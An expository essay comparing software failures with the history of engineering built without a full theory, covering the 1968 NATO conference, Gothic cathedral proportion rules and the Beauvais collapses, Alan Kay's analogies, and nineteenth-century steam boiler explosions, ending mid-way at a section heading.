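# Comparing software and AI failures with the history of unsound engineering

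## What is being compared, and how to test a comparison

Since the 1960s, writers on computing have tried to understand the failures of software, and more recently of artificial intelligence (AI), by comparing them with the failures of older technologies. They usually choose a period when people built large or dangerous things, such as Gothic cathedrals, high-pressure steam boilers and long suspension bridges, before anyone could fully explain why they held. They usually claim that programmers are living through such a period now. Some conclude that programming needs more mathematics, while others conclude from much the same history that it needs inspectors and laws, or simply time. Writers have since extended the claim to machine learning, in which an algorithm derives a program's behaviour from data instead of programmers writing it out line by line.

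### Craft and engineering

A craft is a skill that people learn by doing the work, usually beside someone who has mastered it. A good carpenter can put up a bookshelf that holds but may be unable to say why boards of that thickness are strong enough. In her lecture slides *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, the computer scientist Mary Shaw describes engineering as creating cost-effective solutions to practical problems by applying codified knowledge, which is knowledge recorded in a form others can use. Engineers have reference works that pass on earlier experience, and they can analyse a design on paper to predict how the finished thing will behave. As a result, she writes, ordinary people can do "things that formerly required virtuosos".

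In *The Mind's Eye*, the historian Eugene Ferguson (1977) objected to the assumption that all the knowledge in man-made things must come from science, since craftsmen, designers and inventors settled the shape and dimensions of many everyday objects by other means. We can therefore infer little about how much the builders of an old structure knew from their lack of science.

They lacked a theory, meaning an account of why a thing works that predicts its behaviour in conditions not yet tried. Suppose that a carpenter's one-metre shelf would break under 60 kilograms of books, spread evenly, and that a full row of books on it weighs 20 kilograms. He now wants a two-metre shelf from the same kind of board. He can't work out how much it will hold from his experience with short shelves, but he can from the theory of bending. In an evenly loaded board resting on its two ends, the greatest bending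 moment (a measure of how strongly the load bends the board) is WL/8, where W is the total weight and L the length. The board breaks when this moment reaches a fixed value, so doubling the length halves the breaking weight to 30 kilograms. The longer shelf would therefore break under a full row of books, which weighs 40 kilograms.

The factor of safety is the load a part can bear divided by the load it is expected to bear. It is 60/20, or 3, for the short shelf and 30/40, or 0.75, for the long one. Builders keep it well above 1 because knots can weaken the wood and people may add more books. A carpenter who trusts the old board at the new length is extrapolating, which means building beyond the range in which anyone has tested the design.

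A failure mode is one way a system can fail. A shelf can fail because the board snaps or because the screws pull out of the plaster. A thicker board is less likely to snap, but its extra weight makes the screws slightly more likely to pull out. A large factor of safety against one failure mode does not protect against another that nobody considered.

An engineering code is a written standard for design, construction or inspection. One familiar rule requires the gaps in a stair railing to be too narrow for a small child to slip through. A builder can follow the rule without calculating anything, and an inspector can check it with a ruler.

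### How the comparison entered computing

In October 1968 more than fifty specialists from eleven countries met in Garmisch, West Germany, at a conference sponsored by NATO's Science Committee. Naur and Randell (1969) explain in *Software Engineering*, the conference report, that the organisers chose the phrase "software engineering" to provoke, because it implied that software makers needed the kind of theoretical foundations and practical disciplines that established engineers already had. Randell (1996), in *The 1968/69 NATO Software Engineering Reports*, recalled that the term was "practically unknown" at the time and credited the idea of using it to Fritz Bauer, the conference chairman. Shaw (2002), in *Prospects for an Engineering Discipline of Software*, also dated the coinage to 1968, but her later slides mention reports that Margaret Hamilton, who led work on the Apollo flight software,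 had coined it a few years earlier.

The participants disagreed about what software resembled. Douglas McIlroy of Bell Laboratories ranked software production somewhere below "the more backward construction industries". Robert Graham of MIT said that programmers built systems the way the Wright brothers built aeroplanes: "build the whole thing, push it off the cliff, let it crash", and start again. This is unfair to the Wrights, who flew kites and gliders and tested model wings in a wind tunnel before they fitted an engine in 1903. A participant named Gillette also compared software to aircraft, but to reassure the others, saying that aircraft makers missed their schedules too and that software was a young industry that was learning.

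Edward David, also of Bell Laboratories, came closest to diagnosing the problem. He said that estimates were often accurate to within 10 to 30 percent for tasks similar to earlier ones, but that the risks could not be calculated at all for tasks with novel concepts. He thought this was familiar in every field "lacking a firm theoretical base". In the terms above, programmers could safely repeat earlier work but could not extrapolate from it. Robert Barton, a computer designer, was less troubled by the lack of theory. He proposed that a few people design hardware and software together, and said that nobody had to wait for a theory before starting. He thought there would never be a theory without that way of working.

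The conference record is good evidence of what some able people feared and what they compared it with, but it is less clear how much it proves about the state of software in 1968. Its editors cautioned that it tends to underemphasise the field's achievements. One speaker estimated that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably, and another saw a crisis only in large systems, not in payroll programs or sorting routines. *Dijkstra's Crisis*, a historical study of the years 1968 to 1972, disputes the standard story that the delegates recognised a "software crisis" and endorsed a new discipline as its cure. It argues that the consensus behind that story is "built on sand".

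Many of their complaints were about lateness and cost, where the older disciplines are a poor model. Starr (1998), in an essay on the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg's website, compared software's record with that of the Humber Bridge in England, which planners expected to take four years and cost £23 million. It took nine years and had run up some £145 million in debt by completion. The builders had a mature theory of bridges, but they faced troublesome clay under the foundations, unexpected ground water and a steel shortage. A program's lateness alone is therefore not a sign that its makers lack a theory.

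The best-known form of the comparison is a joke attributed to Weinberg that if builders built the way programmers write programs, "the first woodpecker that came along would destroy civilization". The earliest printed version found by Quote Investigator, a website that traces sayings, is in the winter 1975 issue of *The CoEvolution Quarterly*, where Conrad Schneiker listed it among other mock laws as "Weinberg's Law". In 1978, Paul Dickson's book *The Official Rules* identified the man as Gerald Weinberg, based on an entry in a computerised collection at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Weinberg is therefore the leading candidate for the joke's originator, but this is unproven.

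The joke's serious point is that a tiny defect can bring down a whole program. Its implication that buildings are different is weaker. Warne (2016), in *The Wisdom of Programming Quotes*, answered that buildings and bridges collapse too, and that construction is a bad metaphor anyway because people keep changing software after delivery. Starr gives an example that closely fits the woodpecker. In 1980 the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating oil platform in the North Sea, capsized and 123 people died. A faulty weld on a non-structural bracket for a hydrophone, an underwater microphone, had started a small crack in a bracing tube. The crack grew until the brace broke, other braces followed, one of the supporting pontoons came away, and the platform tipped and flooded.

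A more careful version of the comparison came from Shaw. Shaw (1990), in *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software*, judged that software engineering was not yet a true engineering discipline but could become one, and examined older fields to see what character it might take. McConnell (2001), a writer on software development, credits that article with the idea that fields travel through a progression on their way to professional engineering. Her later slides set out the stages for bridges:

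| Stage | Period in Shaw's slides | What the builders had |
|---|---|---|
| Craft | Romans | Progress by failure and repair; no deliberate use of mathematics to fix size or shape |
| Commercial practice | Renaissance and Industrial Revolution | Longer spans, lighter structures, new materials, rules of thumb about proportions |
| Engineering | From about 1700 | Theories of forces and materials, then tables of material properties, then formal analysis of whole bridges by about 1850 |

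The rules of thumb in the middle row are rules of proportion, which fix the ratios of a structure's parts without calculating forces. One slide shows a fifteenth-century example that sets one dimension of the bridge at a quarter of its height. At the end of the progression, Pennsylvania's transport department now requires its engineers to use a program that automates the design of simple bridges with spans from 18 to 200 feet.

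Shaw's dates need some caution. She places the theory of bending, which she credits to Coulomb and Navier, in the early eighteenth century, but Coulomb was born in 1736 and Navier in 1785, and Navier published his account in 1826. By then the iron bridge at Coalbrookdale, which she also shows, had stood for almost fifty years. Commercial practice therefore preceded the theory by longer than her table suggests, which fits her view that science often arises when people gradually codify what practitioners already do.

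The stages are also not a law that software must follow. McConnell puts Reims Cathedral in the commercial stage, but its thirteenth-century builders fall between the periods on Shaw's slides, so the boundaries depend on who draws them. Shaw also notes that software costs little to manufacture once it is designed, and that intellectual complexity constrains it more than physical law does. In her 2002 article, she writes that the practice called software engineering differs significantly from older forms of engineering.

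### Analogy as a hypothesis and as proof

Peter Naur, one of the two editors of the Garmisch record, said there that software designers are in a similar position to architects and civil engineers who plan towns and industrial plants, and might look to those subjects for ideas about how to attack a design problem. An idea found this way is a hypothesis, and its success in town planning counts for little if it doesn't work in software.

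In *Critical Architecture/Software Theory*, Petricek (2025) similarly compares data structures, the forms in which programs store information, to classical columns, because he wants a vocabulary for criticising software as architects criticise buildings. He acknowledges that the comparison is limited, since people can see a column but a data structure is usually hidden from the user. This difference does little to weaken his argument, because it doesn't require columns and data structures to fail for the same reason.

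Changing the comparison can also change which failures people look for. In *Building Architecture is a Lousy Metaphor for Software Development*, Christian recommends comparing software development to urban renewal instead of construction, and cites Chicago's public housing towers. Most were well engineered, but they failed as places to live. Someone who compares software failures only to collapsing buildings will not look for software that runs perfectly but makes its users worse off.

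It is a different thing to cite an old disaster as proof. The reasoning then goes: the old technology had a certain feature and failed; computing has the feature; so computing will fail. This holds only if the feature brought about the old failure and if nothing in computing stops it from doing so again. When a neighbour's red car loses its brakes, the owner of another red car has learned nothing. If both cars have brake hoses from the same faulty batch, he should leave his at home. Four questions separate the colour from the hose:

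1. Did the old builders lack a theory, have a wrong one, or go beyond a good one?
2. Did that cause the failure?
3. Is the same cause present in computing?
4. What ended the failures: theory, testing, inspection or law?

The carpenter can go wrong in each of the ways that the opening question separates. If he works from experience alone, he has no theory. If he believes that only the thickness of the board matters, he has a wrong theory, and he could find his mistake by loading one long shelf until it breaks. If he applies the bending formula to a shelf in a damp cellar, where the wood slowly rots, he is using a good theory outside its limits, and he needs to learn where those limits are. Saying "They did not understand what they were building" in all three cases hides the fact that they need different remedies.

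Showing that builders lacked a theory doesn't establish that the lack caused a failure. According to Shaw, the Romans had little theory of bridges, yet their construction methods lasted until the nineteenth century. If theory was missing for the structures that stood as well as for those that fell, its absence alone can't explain why some fell. A critic who blames missing theory should be able to say what the theory would have predicted and what the builders would then have done differently.

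The *Kielland* accident resembles software failures in some respects but not others. Engineers in 1980 knew about metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, so they did not lack the theory. Fatigue has no counterpart in a program, which does not weaken with use. But an independent agency had certified the platform, and it went to sea with a crack about three inches long. Starr, drawing on an earlier study of the accident, explains that the inspectors may have missed the crack because nobody regarded that part of the brace as critical. Their long experience was with ships, which naturally resist this kind of fatigue. Starr argues that software reviewers can make the same mistake, because they find the kinds of defect they have met before and the technology changes fast enough to make that experience obsolete.

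The answer to the last question affects what should be done next. If better theory ended a run of accidents, the history supports research. If inspection or a legal limit ended it while the theory was still poor, the history supports regulating before the science is complete. The answer can also be a mixture. After the *Kielland* capsized, inspectors checked its sister rigs and found similar cracks. They didn't need a new theory of metal to find them, but they did need to have learned from the wreck which part of the brace to inspect.

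## Gothic cathedrals and software built without a theory

Gothic cathedrals are the standard example of large structures built without a theory. Masons designed most of them between the twelfth and fifteenth centuries, but engineers began to apply a scientific theory of structures only in the nineteenth (Huerta, 2006, *Galileo was Wrong*). Many of the buildings still stand, so the masons must have had a partial substitute for theory. The comparison with software depends on what that substitute was.

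### Templates and rules of proportion

A cathedral's master mason was both its architect and its engineer. In *Why ancient cathedrals stand up*, the Cambridge engineer Jacques Heyman describes how masons rose from apprentice to journeyman to master, and how outstanding masters trained further in a design office before they took charge of a major building. Much of their knowledge consisted of rules of proportion, and Heyman calls the use of these rules "design by numbers". He traces such rules back through the Roman writer Vitruvius to a builder's manual of about 600 BC, part of which survives in the biblical book of Ezekiel.

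In a late Gothic manuscript that Huerta quotes, every other measurement comes from the span of the choir, the eastern part of the church. The wall is a tenth of the span thick, and the buttress, the block of masonry that props the wall from outside, is three tenths deep. A choir 10 metres wide therefore has 1-metre walls and 3-metre buttresses, and doubling the width doubles both. The mason then worked out the sizes of the stone ribs and window bars from the thickness of the wall by drawing squares inside squares.

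Another rule, from a handbook of 1643, needed no numbers. The mason divided the curve of the arch into three equal parts, drew a straight line from one of the dividing points to the nearer foot of the arch, and extended it past the foot by its own length. The end of the line marked the outer face of the buttress. For a semicircular arch, this makes the buttress's depth a quarter of the span. The rule correctly gives flatter arches deeper buttresses, since they push outwards harder.

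*First Principles* (Ceriani Sebregondi and Schofield, 2016) explains why masons preferred geometry to arithmetic. A geometrical construction worked in any unit of length and at any scale, masons could remember it as a series of steps, and it produced awkward lengths, such as the diagonal of a square, without calculation. Masons learned these procedures by word of mouth on building sites. A few masters later printed them, including Mathes Roriczer, whose 1486 booklet shows how to develop a pinnacle from a square. The booklets give the steps but don't explain why they work.

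Once the master had settled a shape, the stonecutters worked from a template of the stone's profile. David Turnbull, who studies the history of knowledge, argues that the masons who rebuilt Chartres after the fire of 1194 had no overall plan and designed the parts with templates as they needed them. No Man Walks Alone's *Craft as Design*, a short essay on a clothing retailer's website, summarises his view that the cathedral was also a laboratory, where masons kept the designs that stayed up. The essay is a weak source for such a large claim, but a study of buttresses by Robert Mark and William Clark supports a similar view. According to the summary in Scientific American's *Notre Dame's Architectural Legacy*, builders used the cathedrals as models, changed designs when structural problems appeared, and quickly passed what they learned between sites.

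*Plotting Gothic* (Murray, 2014) notes that most historians agree that medieval builders combined geometry and arithmetic. But historians have reached little consensus on how builders laid out any particular church.

### Divine proportion and the dispute at Milan

The masons may have had a religious reason for trusting their rules. In a passage from *The Gothic Enterprise* quoted in the Laboratorium blog post *Faith-Based Architecture*, Robert Scott writes that they modelled their buildings on divine order. They saw that order as geometrically proportional and plainly stable, so they assumed that a building with strict proportions would be stable too. When a cathedral failed, they concluded that its builders had departed from those proportions. Scott adds that some designers believed a building in distress would "magically stabilize" if they kept building until its geometry was complete.

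If the masons did reason this way, their reasoning was bad, because no building could count against the rule. They would have taken a standing cathedral as confirmation of the rule and a fallen one as proof that somebody had broken it. Any large church has enough irregularities for a critic to find one after a collapse.

The records of Milan Cathedral are a rare account of what builders argued about. Work began in 1386 on a plan 96 braccia wide (a braccio is roughly 0.6 metres), with a nave of 32 and four aisles of 16 each. As the walls of the east end rose, the authorities had to decide how high to make the piers and vaults. In 1391 Gabriele Stornaloco, an expert in geometry from Piacenza, proposed using equilateral triangles to set the heights. A triangle 16 braccia wide is almost 14 high, so he made the main heights multiples of 14. The vaults would begin at 28 braccia in the outer aisles,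 42 in the inner aisles and 56 in the nave, where they would rise to 84.

Ceriani Sebregondi and Schofield think that Stornaloco's job was to guarantee the geometry of a scheme that already existed. They disagree with earlier historians, who supposed that the masons had called him in because they could not calculate the height of a triangle. A mason could draw the triangle to scale and measure it. A simple fraction also gave a good answer, since 96 × 26/30 is 83.2 and the exact height is 83.14.

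The builders then lowered some of Stornaloco's heights, and in 1400 the French expert Jean Mignot proposed going back to the original plan. Their dispute produced the famous sentence *ars sine scientia nihil est*, which the artist Verostko translates as "art without knowledge is nothing". *(Ars sine scientia) or rather (Ars sine geometria)*, a study of the debate, traces the sentence to the minutes of a meeting on 25 January 1400. Mignot had no theory of forces, although to a modern reader the sentence sounds like a scientist's rebuke to craftsmen who lacked a theory. His *scientia* was the accumulated knowledge of the profession and, on Verostko's account, included his favoured geometric and theological schemes. According to the study's abstract, Mignot wanted to return to Stornaloco's project because it matched the sacred building to God's perfect world.

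This supports Scott's view, at least for one prominent expert. The builders at Milan also did not always treat the divine scheme as binding. They kept the vaults lower than Stornaloco had first proposed, and the cathedral still stands. Ceriani Sebregondi and Schofield reject the common picture of the Milanese as amateurs beside the foreign experts, and Gray (2026), in *A New Perspective on "Ars" and "Scientia"*, finds evidence in the same archives that the building site was collaborative and multicultural.

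### Why the rule worked

In 1638 Galileo argued that rules of proportion could not be right for structures of every size. If a builder enlarges a structure and keeps its shape, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but the cross-sections that carry the weight grow only with the square. Large structures are therefore weaker in proportion than small ones, and Galileo concluded that nobody could build "palaces, or temples of enormous size". Huerta shows that many historians accepted this argument, which engineers call the square-cube law, as a refutation of the masons' rules. One of these historians, William Parsons, described the masons' lack of strength tests and calculations as "a vicious circle of ignorance".

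The law is correct, but it matters only when a structure is close to breaking under its own weight, and a cathedral is far from that point. Whether stone breaks depends on stress, which is force divided by the area that carries it. Nineteenth-century engineers expressed the strength of a stone as the height a plain column of it could reach before crushing its own base. Heyman gives 2 kilometres for a medium sandstone and 10 for granite, whereas the vault at Beauvais, the tallest in any Gothic cathedral, is 48 metres high. The stress in the piers under a cathedral's tower is less than a tenth of the stone's crushing strength. It is about a hundredth in flying buttresses and the webs of vaults, and about a thousandth in infill panels.

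A stone building is much more likely to fail by instability, when its parts tip or fold, than by its stones breaking. In an arch, each stone leans on the next, and the forces between them run down each side to the ground. The line of thrust joins the points where these forces cross the joints. Robert Hooke explained its shape in 1675 by comparing it to a hanging chain turned upside down, with stones that push on their neighbours in place of links that pull. Stones with weak mortar can push but hardly pull, so the line of thrust has to stay inside the masonry.

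If the line of thrust touches the surface of the arch, the joint there can open like a hinge. An arch with three hinges still stands, and old arches often have them because their supports have moved apart slightly. A fourth hinge can make the arch fold up. A semicircular arch must be at least about 1/18 as thick as its span to contain any line of thrust. Masons made such arches two or three times as thick as this minimum, and engineers call the ratio of actual to minimum thickness the geometrical factor of safety. It measures how far the arch is from folding, unlike the factor of safety for loads, which measures how far the stone is from breaking.

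Huerta uses the same arch to show the danger of designing only against breaking. In ordinary sandstone, adding 8 centimetres reduces the stress to a fifth of the crushing strength. The arch is then 1.08 metres thick and passes the strength test, but it is on the verge of collapse. The mason's rule of proportion has no theory behind it, but it gives a thickness of 2 or 3 metres, so it is safer here than a sound theory of the wrong failure mode.

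Engineers found a theory of the right failure mode in the twentieth century. They first worked out the mathematics for steel frames, and in 1966 Heyman applied it to masonry by assuming that the stone never crushes, the joints resist no tension, and the stones never slide. The main result, the safe theorem, is that if a designer can find any set of internal forces that balances the loads and lies everywhere within the masonry, the structure cannot collapse under those loads. The designer does not have to know the actual internal forces, which is useful because they change whenever a foundation settles or some mortar decays.

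The theorem explains why the masons could ignore scale. If a builder doubles every dimension of an arch, each stone becomes eight times as heavy, but the forces between the stones keep their directions because all the weights grow by the same factor. The line of thrust therefore keeps its shape and doubles in size with the arch. If it lay within the small arch, it lies within the large one. In *Block models of the masonry arch and vault*, Huerta adds that this makes it safe to scale up the behaviour of a small model, which helps to explain how masonry progressed so far from Roman times to the Renaissance.

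Doubling every dimension of a stone pier brings the stone nearer to crushing, but it still has strength to spare. The table compares the effect of doubling on a stone pier that starts at a tenth of its crushing strength and an iron beam that starts at three fifths of its breaking stress. Each carries only its own weight or that of the masonry above it.

| When every dimension doubles | Stone pier | Iron beam |
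|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8 times | 8 times |
| What the weight does | Presses down 8 times as hard | Bends the beam 16 times as hard, since the span has also doubled |
| Resistance of the cross-section | 4 times (area) | 8 times (area × depth) |
| Stress | 2 times | 2 times |
| Share of the breaking stress | From 1/10 to 1/5 | From 3/5 to 6/5 |
| Result | Stands | Breaks |

Under the square-cube law, doubling the size of the pier and the beam doubles the stress in both. The pier survives because its factor of safety falls only from 10 to 5, while the beam fails because its factor started below 2 and falls below 1. The pier would reach its limit at ten times its original size. For a semicircular arch with a geometrical factor of safety of 2, Huerta puts the greatest span at (2/π) × σ/γ, where σ is the stress the designer allows and γ is the weight of a cubic metre of the stone. If the allowed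 stress is a fifth of the crushing strength of ordinary sandstone, the limit is about 128 metres. The bridge at Trezzo in northern Italy, finished in 1377, spanned 72 metres, and nobody built a longer masonry span until after 1900.

Huerta goes too far when he concludes that medieval masters understood masonry better than engineers do today. The masters knew which shapes stood, but they could not have learned from their rules that those rules failed in iron. Huerta also argues that great buildings could hardly have survived for centuries if their builders had used an incorrect method. This argument is weak on its own, because we can't count the buildings that fell. The safe theorem is better evidence, since it explains why the method worked without relying on the survivors.

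### What the rule left out

Even in a stone church, a rule of proportion applies to only part of the structure. The high roof above the vault is timber, and its beams bend, so the table's right-hand column describes it better than the left. Heyman notes that timber roofs also tend to spread and push the walls apart, and that the upper flying buttresses at Westminster Abbey are there partly to control this.

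Doubling every dimension of a church doubles its pressure on the soil, which is no stronger than before, and soft soil may sink unevenly. At the same speed, wind pushes four times as hard on the larger church, but eight times as much weight resists it, so the larger church should be steadier. However, a taller church also reaches into faster wind, and gusts can shake slender parts in ways that a steady push does not.

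Tall piers can also buckle, bowing sideways and giving way before the stone crushes. Enlarging a pier without changing its shape raises the stress in it but not the stress at which it buckles. The reserve against buckling therefore shrinks as a building is scaled up by the mason's rule, and a slender pier may not have had a tenfold reserve to begin with.

A rule for the finished building is also of little use during the years of construction. An arch needs a temporary timber frame under it until the last stone is in place, and a vault's buttresses must be there before it pushes against them. So it was sometimes reasonable for Scott's masons to think that an unstable structure might become stable once it was complete. Extra weight in the right place can also stabilize a structure. In the cathedral at Palma de Mallorca, the weight of stone pyramids piled above the vaults helps the slender piers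 withstand the sideways push from the aisles.

### The collapses at Beauvais

The builders of Beauvais Cathedral in northern France finished its high choir in 1272. In November 1284, the choir's flying buttresses broke and much of the vault fell. Crushed pillars are unlikely to have caused the collapse. Huerta lists the stress in the main pillars as 1.3 newtons per square millimetre, lower than in those of St Peter's in Rome (1.7) or Hagia Sophia (2.2). Experts disagree about the actual cause.

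Vernhes, Renault and Zotna, in *Cathédrale de Beauvais*, review the main explanations for the collapse. The nineteenth-century architect Viollet-le-Duc blamed slim shafts, each cut from a single stone, that stood beside walls built in many courses. He argued that the mortar in the walls slowly compressed but the shafts could not, until they snapped and the flying buttresses failed. Others have blamed wind gusts that made the buttresses sway, and the cathedral's own website, Cathédrale de Beauvais, also lists a storm as a likely cause. Heyman calculated that the structure was sound and noted that it had stood for twelve years, so he suspected that the ground beneath it had kept settling.

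Vernhes and colleagues reject that last explanation because the old river deposits and weathered chalk under the choir drain too freely to keep settling for years after the load is in place. The men who repaired the choir also put more weight on the foundations without strengthening them. They stiffened the upper parts instead, which Vernhes and colleagues take as a clue to what had gone wrong. They believe the builders decided partway through the work to raise the vaults by several metres, after sizing the supports below for a lower building. Small, permanent movements then loosened the ribs of the vaults over the following years.

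Two further studies examine possible weaknesses that Heyman's calculation did not include. Quintas (1995) found that the arches across the choir could not have carried the vault under one possible distribution of its load, and suggested that part of the structure had become unstable. Como (2009), in *The Collapse of the Beauvais Cathedral in 1284*, considers whether the piers could have buckled because they were slender, loaded off-centre and built with mortar that slowly deforms under pressure.

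If Vernhes and colleagues are right, the builders got into trouble by abandoning tested proportions, and a pious mason who blamed the collapse on a departure from the rule of proportion would have been correct for the wrong reason. If Como is right, the structure failed in a way the rule did not cover, and following it strictly might not have prevented the collapse. There is too little evidence to decide between these explanations. The masons did not need a theory to repair the damage. They put a new pier between each pair of old ones, turning three bays into six, and finished in about 1340.

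The collapse in 1573 has a clearer cause. The builders had raised a tower about 153 metres high over the crossing, where the choir and the arms of the church meet. The tower and the four piers under it weighed about 10,000 tonnes. The choir braced the piers on the east and the arms braced them on the north and south, but nobody had yet built the nave that should have braced them on the west. Witnesses described slow, visible movement for months and even years before the tower fell, so Vernhes and colleagues doubt that wind caused the collapse. They allow that soft ground may have hastened it. The western piers still lean by as much as 35 centimetres at a height of 40 metres.

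The tower at Beauvais lacked the support its designers were counting on, which the nave would have provided if it had been finished first. Height alone does not explain the failure. According to the Cathédrale de Beauvais website, Ulm in Germany has a spire of 161.5 metres, which builders completed in the nineteenth century after adapting the church's structure to carry it.

### Pyramids, arches and software

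Alan Kay, who led the team that invented the programming language Smalltalk, is the best-known person in computing to use old buildings as an analogy. In an October 1997 talk, *The computer revolution hasn't happened yet* (Computer History Museum, 1997), he compared the programs of the 1960s to a doghouse. Anyone can nail some boards together and get one that stays up. *Pyramids and cathedrals* (Sironi, 2013) transcribes his account of what happens when carpenters enlarge the doghouse by a factor of 100 to make a cathedral. Its mass grows by a factor of a million but its strength by only ten thousand, so it collapses into rubble. The carpenters can then find a new idea, as the builders of arches did, or they can cover the rubble with limestone and say they wanted a pyramid all along, which Kay said accounts for much of the structure of modern operating systems.

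Kay's arithmetic is right for a doghouse made of boards, which have to resist bending, but it does not work for stone. A stone arch three feet across, enlarged a hundred times, would span about 91 metres, which is still within Huerta's limit of 128 metres. The Gothic builders Kay admired relied on the kind of enlargement he was mocking, and it worked well for them because they were enlarging arches. This supports his main point that the arrangement of the parts matters more than the amount of material. He also claimed that Chartres contains less material than the Parthenon, but gave no figures for either building.

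Kay's new idea was object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of self-contained parts, called objects, that send messages to one another. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Alan Kay* (2004), he compared most current software to a pyramid of millions of bricks with "no structural integrity". The comparison is unfair to the pyramids, which have outlasted both cathedrals and software, though they do waste stone and labour. He likened his group's language, Smalltalk, to a Gothic cathedral because a few ideas had let the group make large structures out of little material, but he added that this did not put them much past the engineering of a thousand years ago.

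Kay used the pyramid to complain about the labour software requires as well as its design. In Educom Review's *Alan Kay* (1999), he contrasted the several hundred thousand people who worked for about twenty years on the Great Pyramid with the fewer than 3,000 who built the Empire State Building in under eleven months. He said no software engineering existed that would let anyone do the same with a program. He also complained that no professional body certified programmers and that software had nothing like the building laws that bring architects and engineers into construction. The comparison therefore led him to two separate remedies, better design ideas and professional regulation, neither of which could replace the other.

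Kay's most careful version of the comparison is *Software Art, Engineering, Mathematics, or Science* (2001), which described current practice as an "ad hoc cookbook of recipes" that had somewhat worked in the past. He wrote that builders had never been able to calculate from the fundamental particles of matter whether a bridge would stand. Instead, they made large structures as well as they could and then studied them as if nature had provided them. He thought programmers should do the same, in systems they could easily take apart and change. The cathedral builders fit this description well, and their experience supports him as long as a failure shows people what to change, as when the tower at Beauvais leaned for months before it fell.

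In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Eric Raymond uses the cathedral differently, as a metaphor for software that a small group of experts plans and builds in private. He contrasts this with open-source projects that anyone can join. His subject is how people organise their work. The metaphor fits real cathedrals poorly, because masons changed their plans over generations and borrowed from one another's buildings.

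### Whether software has a rule that survives a change of scale

The cathedral masons' reasons may have been unsound, but their rule largely worked, because stone was far stronger than it needed to be and stability depended on shape. The history therefore doesn't support the claim that programs will collapse because programmers, like the masons, have no theory. But it would reassure us about software only if programs had a similar reserve of strength and a similar rule. Such a reserve is a safety margin, which bridge designers handle very differently from programmers.

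Kay offered the Internet as an example of a design that survives enlargement. According to the notes in catonmat's *The Computer Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he told his audience in 1997 that it had grown by a factor of 100 million since 1969 without ever stopping, and that as far as he could tell, none of the original code remained. In the 1999 interview he credited its lack of central control and a design that let it detect and correct errors as it grew. Computers of every kind could join because they only had to agree on a simple way of passing messages.

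The Internet is a good candidate, but it did not grow as smoothly as this suggests. In 1986 congestion cut the flow of data on some links to a tiny fraction of its normal rate, and engineers had to change the way computers paced their transmissions. The Internet is also a single system that people repaired continually while it grew. A mason could use a rule to work out the thickness of the next wall before he laid a stone, but the Internet offers no comparable figure to someone planning a hospital's records system. Kay told ACM Queue that as his group grew more ambitious, they found all kinds of things even in Smalltalk that did not scale as they should.

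Software does have exact laws of scale for the amount of work a program does. Suppose a program looks for duplicate customers by comparing every customer with every other. It makes 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 customers and 1,999,000 for 2,000, so doubling the customers means about four times the work. If the program first sorts the customers by name, which puts duplicates side by side, the same doubling raises the work from roughly 10,000 steps to roughly 22,000. A programmer can therefore predict which design will become too slow before there are any customers. These laws resemble Galileo's more than the masons', since they show the size at which a design stops being practical.

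They don't show whether the program gives the right answers, and no known ratio between a program's parts will keep it correct as it grows. One reason is that a larger program is rarely an enlarged copy of a smaller one. A mason who doubled the size of a design got the same joints in the same arrangement, only bigger. A programmer who goes from 10 components to 20 raises the number of pairs that might interfere from 45 to 190, and has never seen most of those pairs work together.

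## Exploding steam boilers and the Therac-25

The iron shell of a high-pressure steam boiler had much less spare strength than the stone in a cathedral, and in the nineteenth century boilers exploded often enough to change the law. In 1992 Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington, used their history to warn her colleagues about software. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), she argues that economic pressure was putting computers in control of dangerous machines before anyone knew how to make software safe, as it had once put high-pressure steam into boats and factories. She also describes what eventually reduced the explosions, which most such comparisons leave out.

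### Why boilers burst

The engines that James Watt and Matthew Boulton sold in the late eighteenth century ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Watt opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England introduced high-pressure engines. According to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), American river steamboats ran at 50 to 125 psi at first and at more than 200 psi by the mid-1850s. Boatmen wanted these engines because they were light, cheap and powerful enough to push a boat against a swift current.

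A steamboat boiler was a long iron cylinder. Imagine slicing it lengthwise into two halves. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter times the length. Two strips of iron, one along each side, hold them together, and the area of the strips is twice the plate thickness times the length. Dividing the force by the area gives the stress in the iron:

stress = pressure × radius / plate thickness

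The same reasoning gives half this stress for a cut across the cylinder, so an overloaded boiler tends to split along its length.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a typical river boiler as 42 inches across, with plate a quarter inch thick. At 110 psi, the stress is 110 × 21 / 0.25, or 9,240 psi. Good wrought-iron plate broke at about 50,000 psi, but a seam with a single row of rivets kept only a little over half that strength, or about 28,000 psi. The factor of safety is therefore about 3. The table shows what happens when rust thins the plate at the seam or the engineer raises the pressure.

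| Plate thickness at the seam | Stress at 110 psi | Factor of safety | Stress at 200 psi | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 inch (new) | 9,240 psi | 3.0 | 16,800 psi | 1.7 |
| 3/16 inch | 12,320 psi | 2.3 | 22,400 psi | 1.25 |
| 1/8 inch | 18,480 psi | 1.5 | 33,600 psi | 0.8 (bursts) |

At Watt's 15 psi, the new boiler would have had a factor of safety of 22, so most of the plate could have rusted away before the boiler burst. Some boilers were also thin when new. Bernhardt reports plate only 3/16 of an inch thick, and boilers whose sides visibly moved in and out as the engine's valves opened and closed.

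Heat weakened the iron too. Hot gases from the fire passed through flues, tubes that ran through the water. If the water fell below the top of a flue, the bare metal could become red-hot. Bernhardt says that a steamboat boiler typically had only an inch of water above its flues, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. The pumps that refilled a steamboat's boiler ran off the engine, so they stopped when the boat docked, while the fire kept burning. Langlois and colleagues note that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks.

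A split boiler did far more damage than a burst water pipe because its water was well above the normal boiling point and stayed liquid only under pressure. Much of the water flashed into steam when the shell opened. When the *Knoxville* exploded at New Orleans in 1850, the blast threw the boat's iron safe over two other boats and into a third.

### Why safety valves and plugs disappointed

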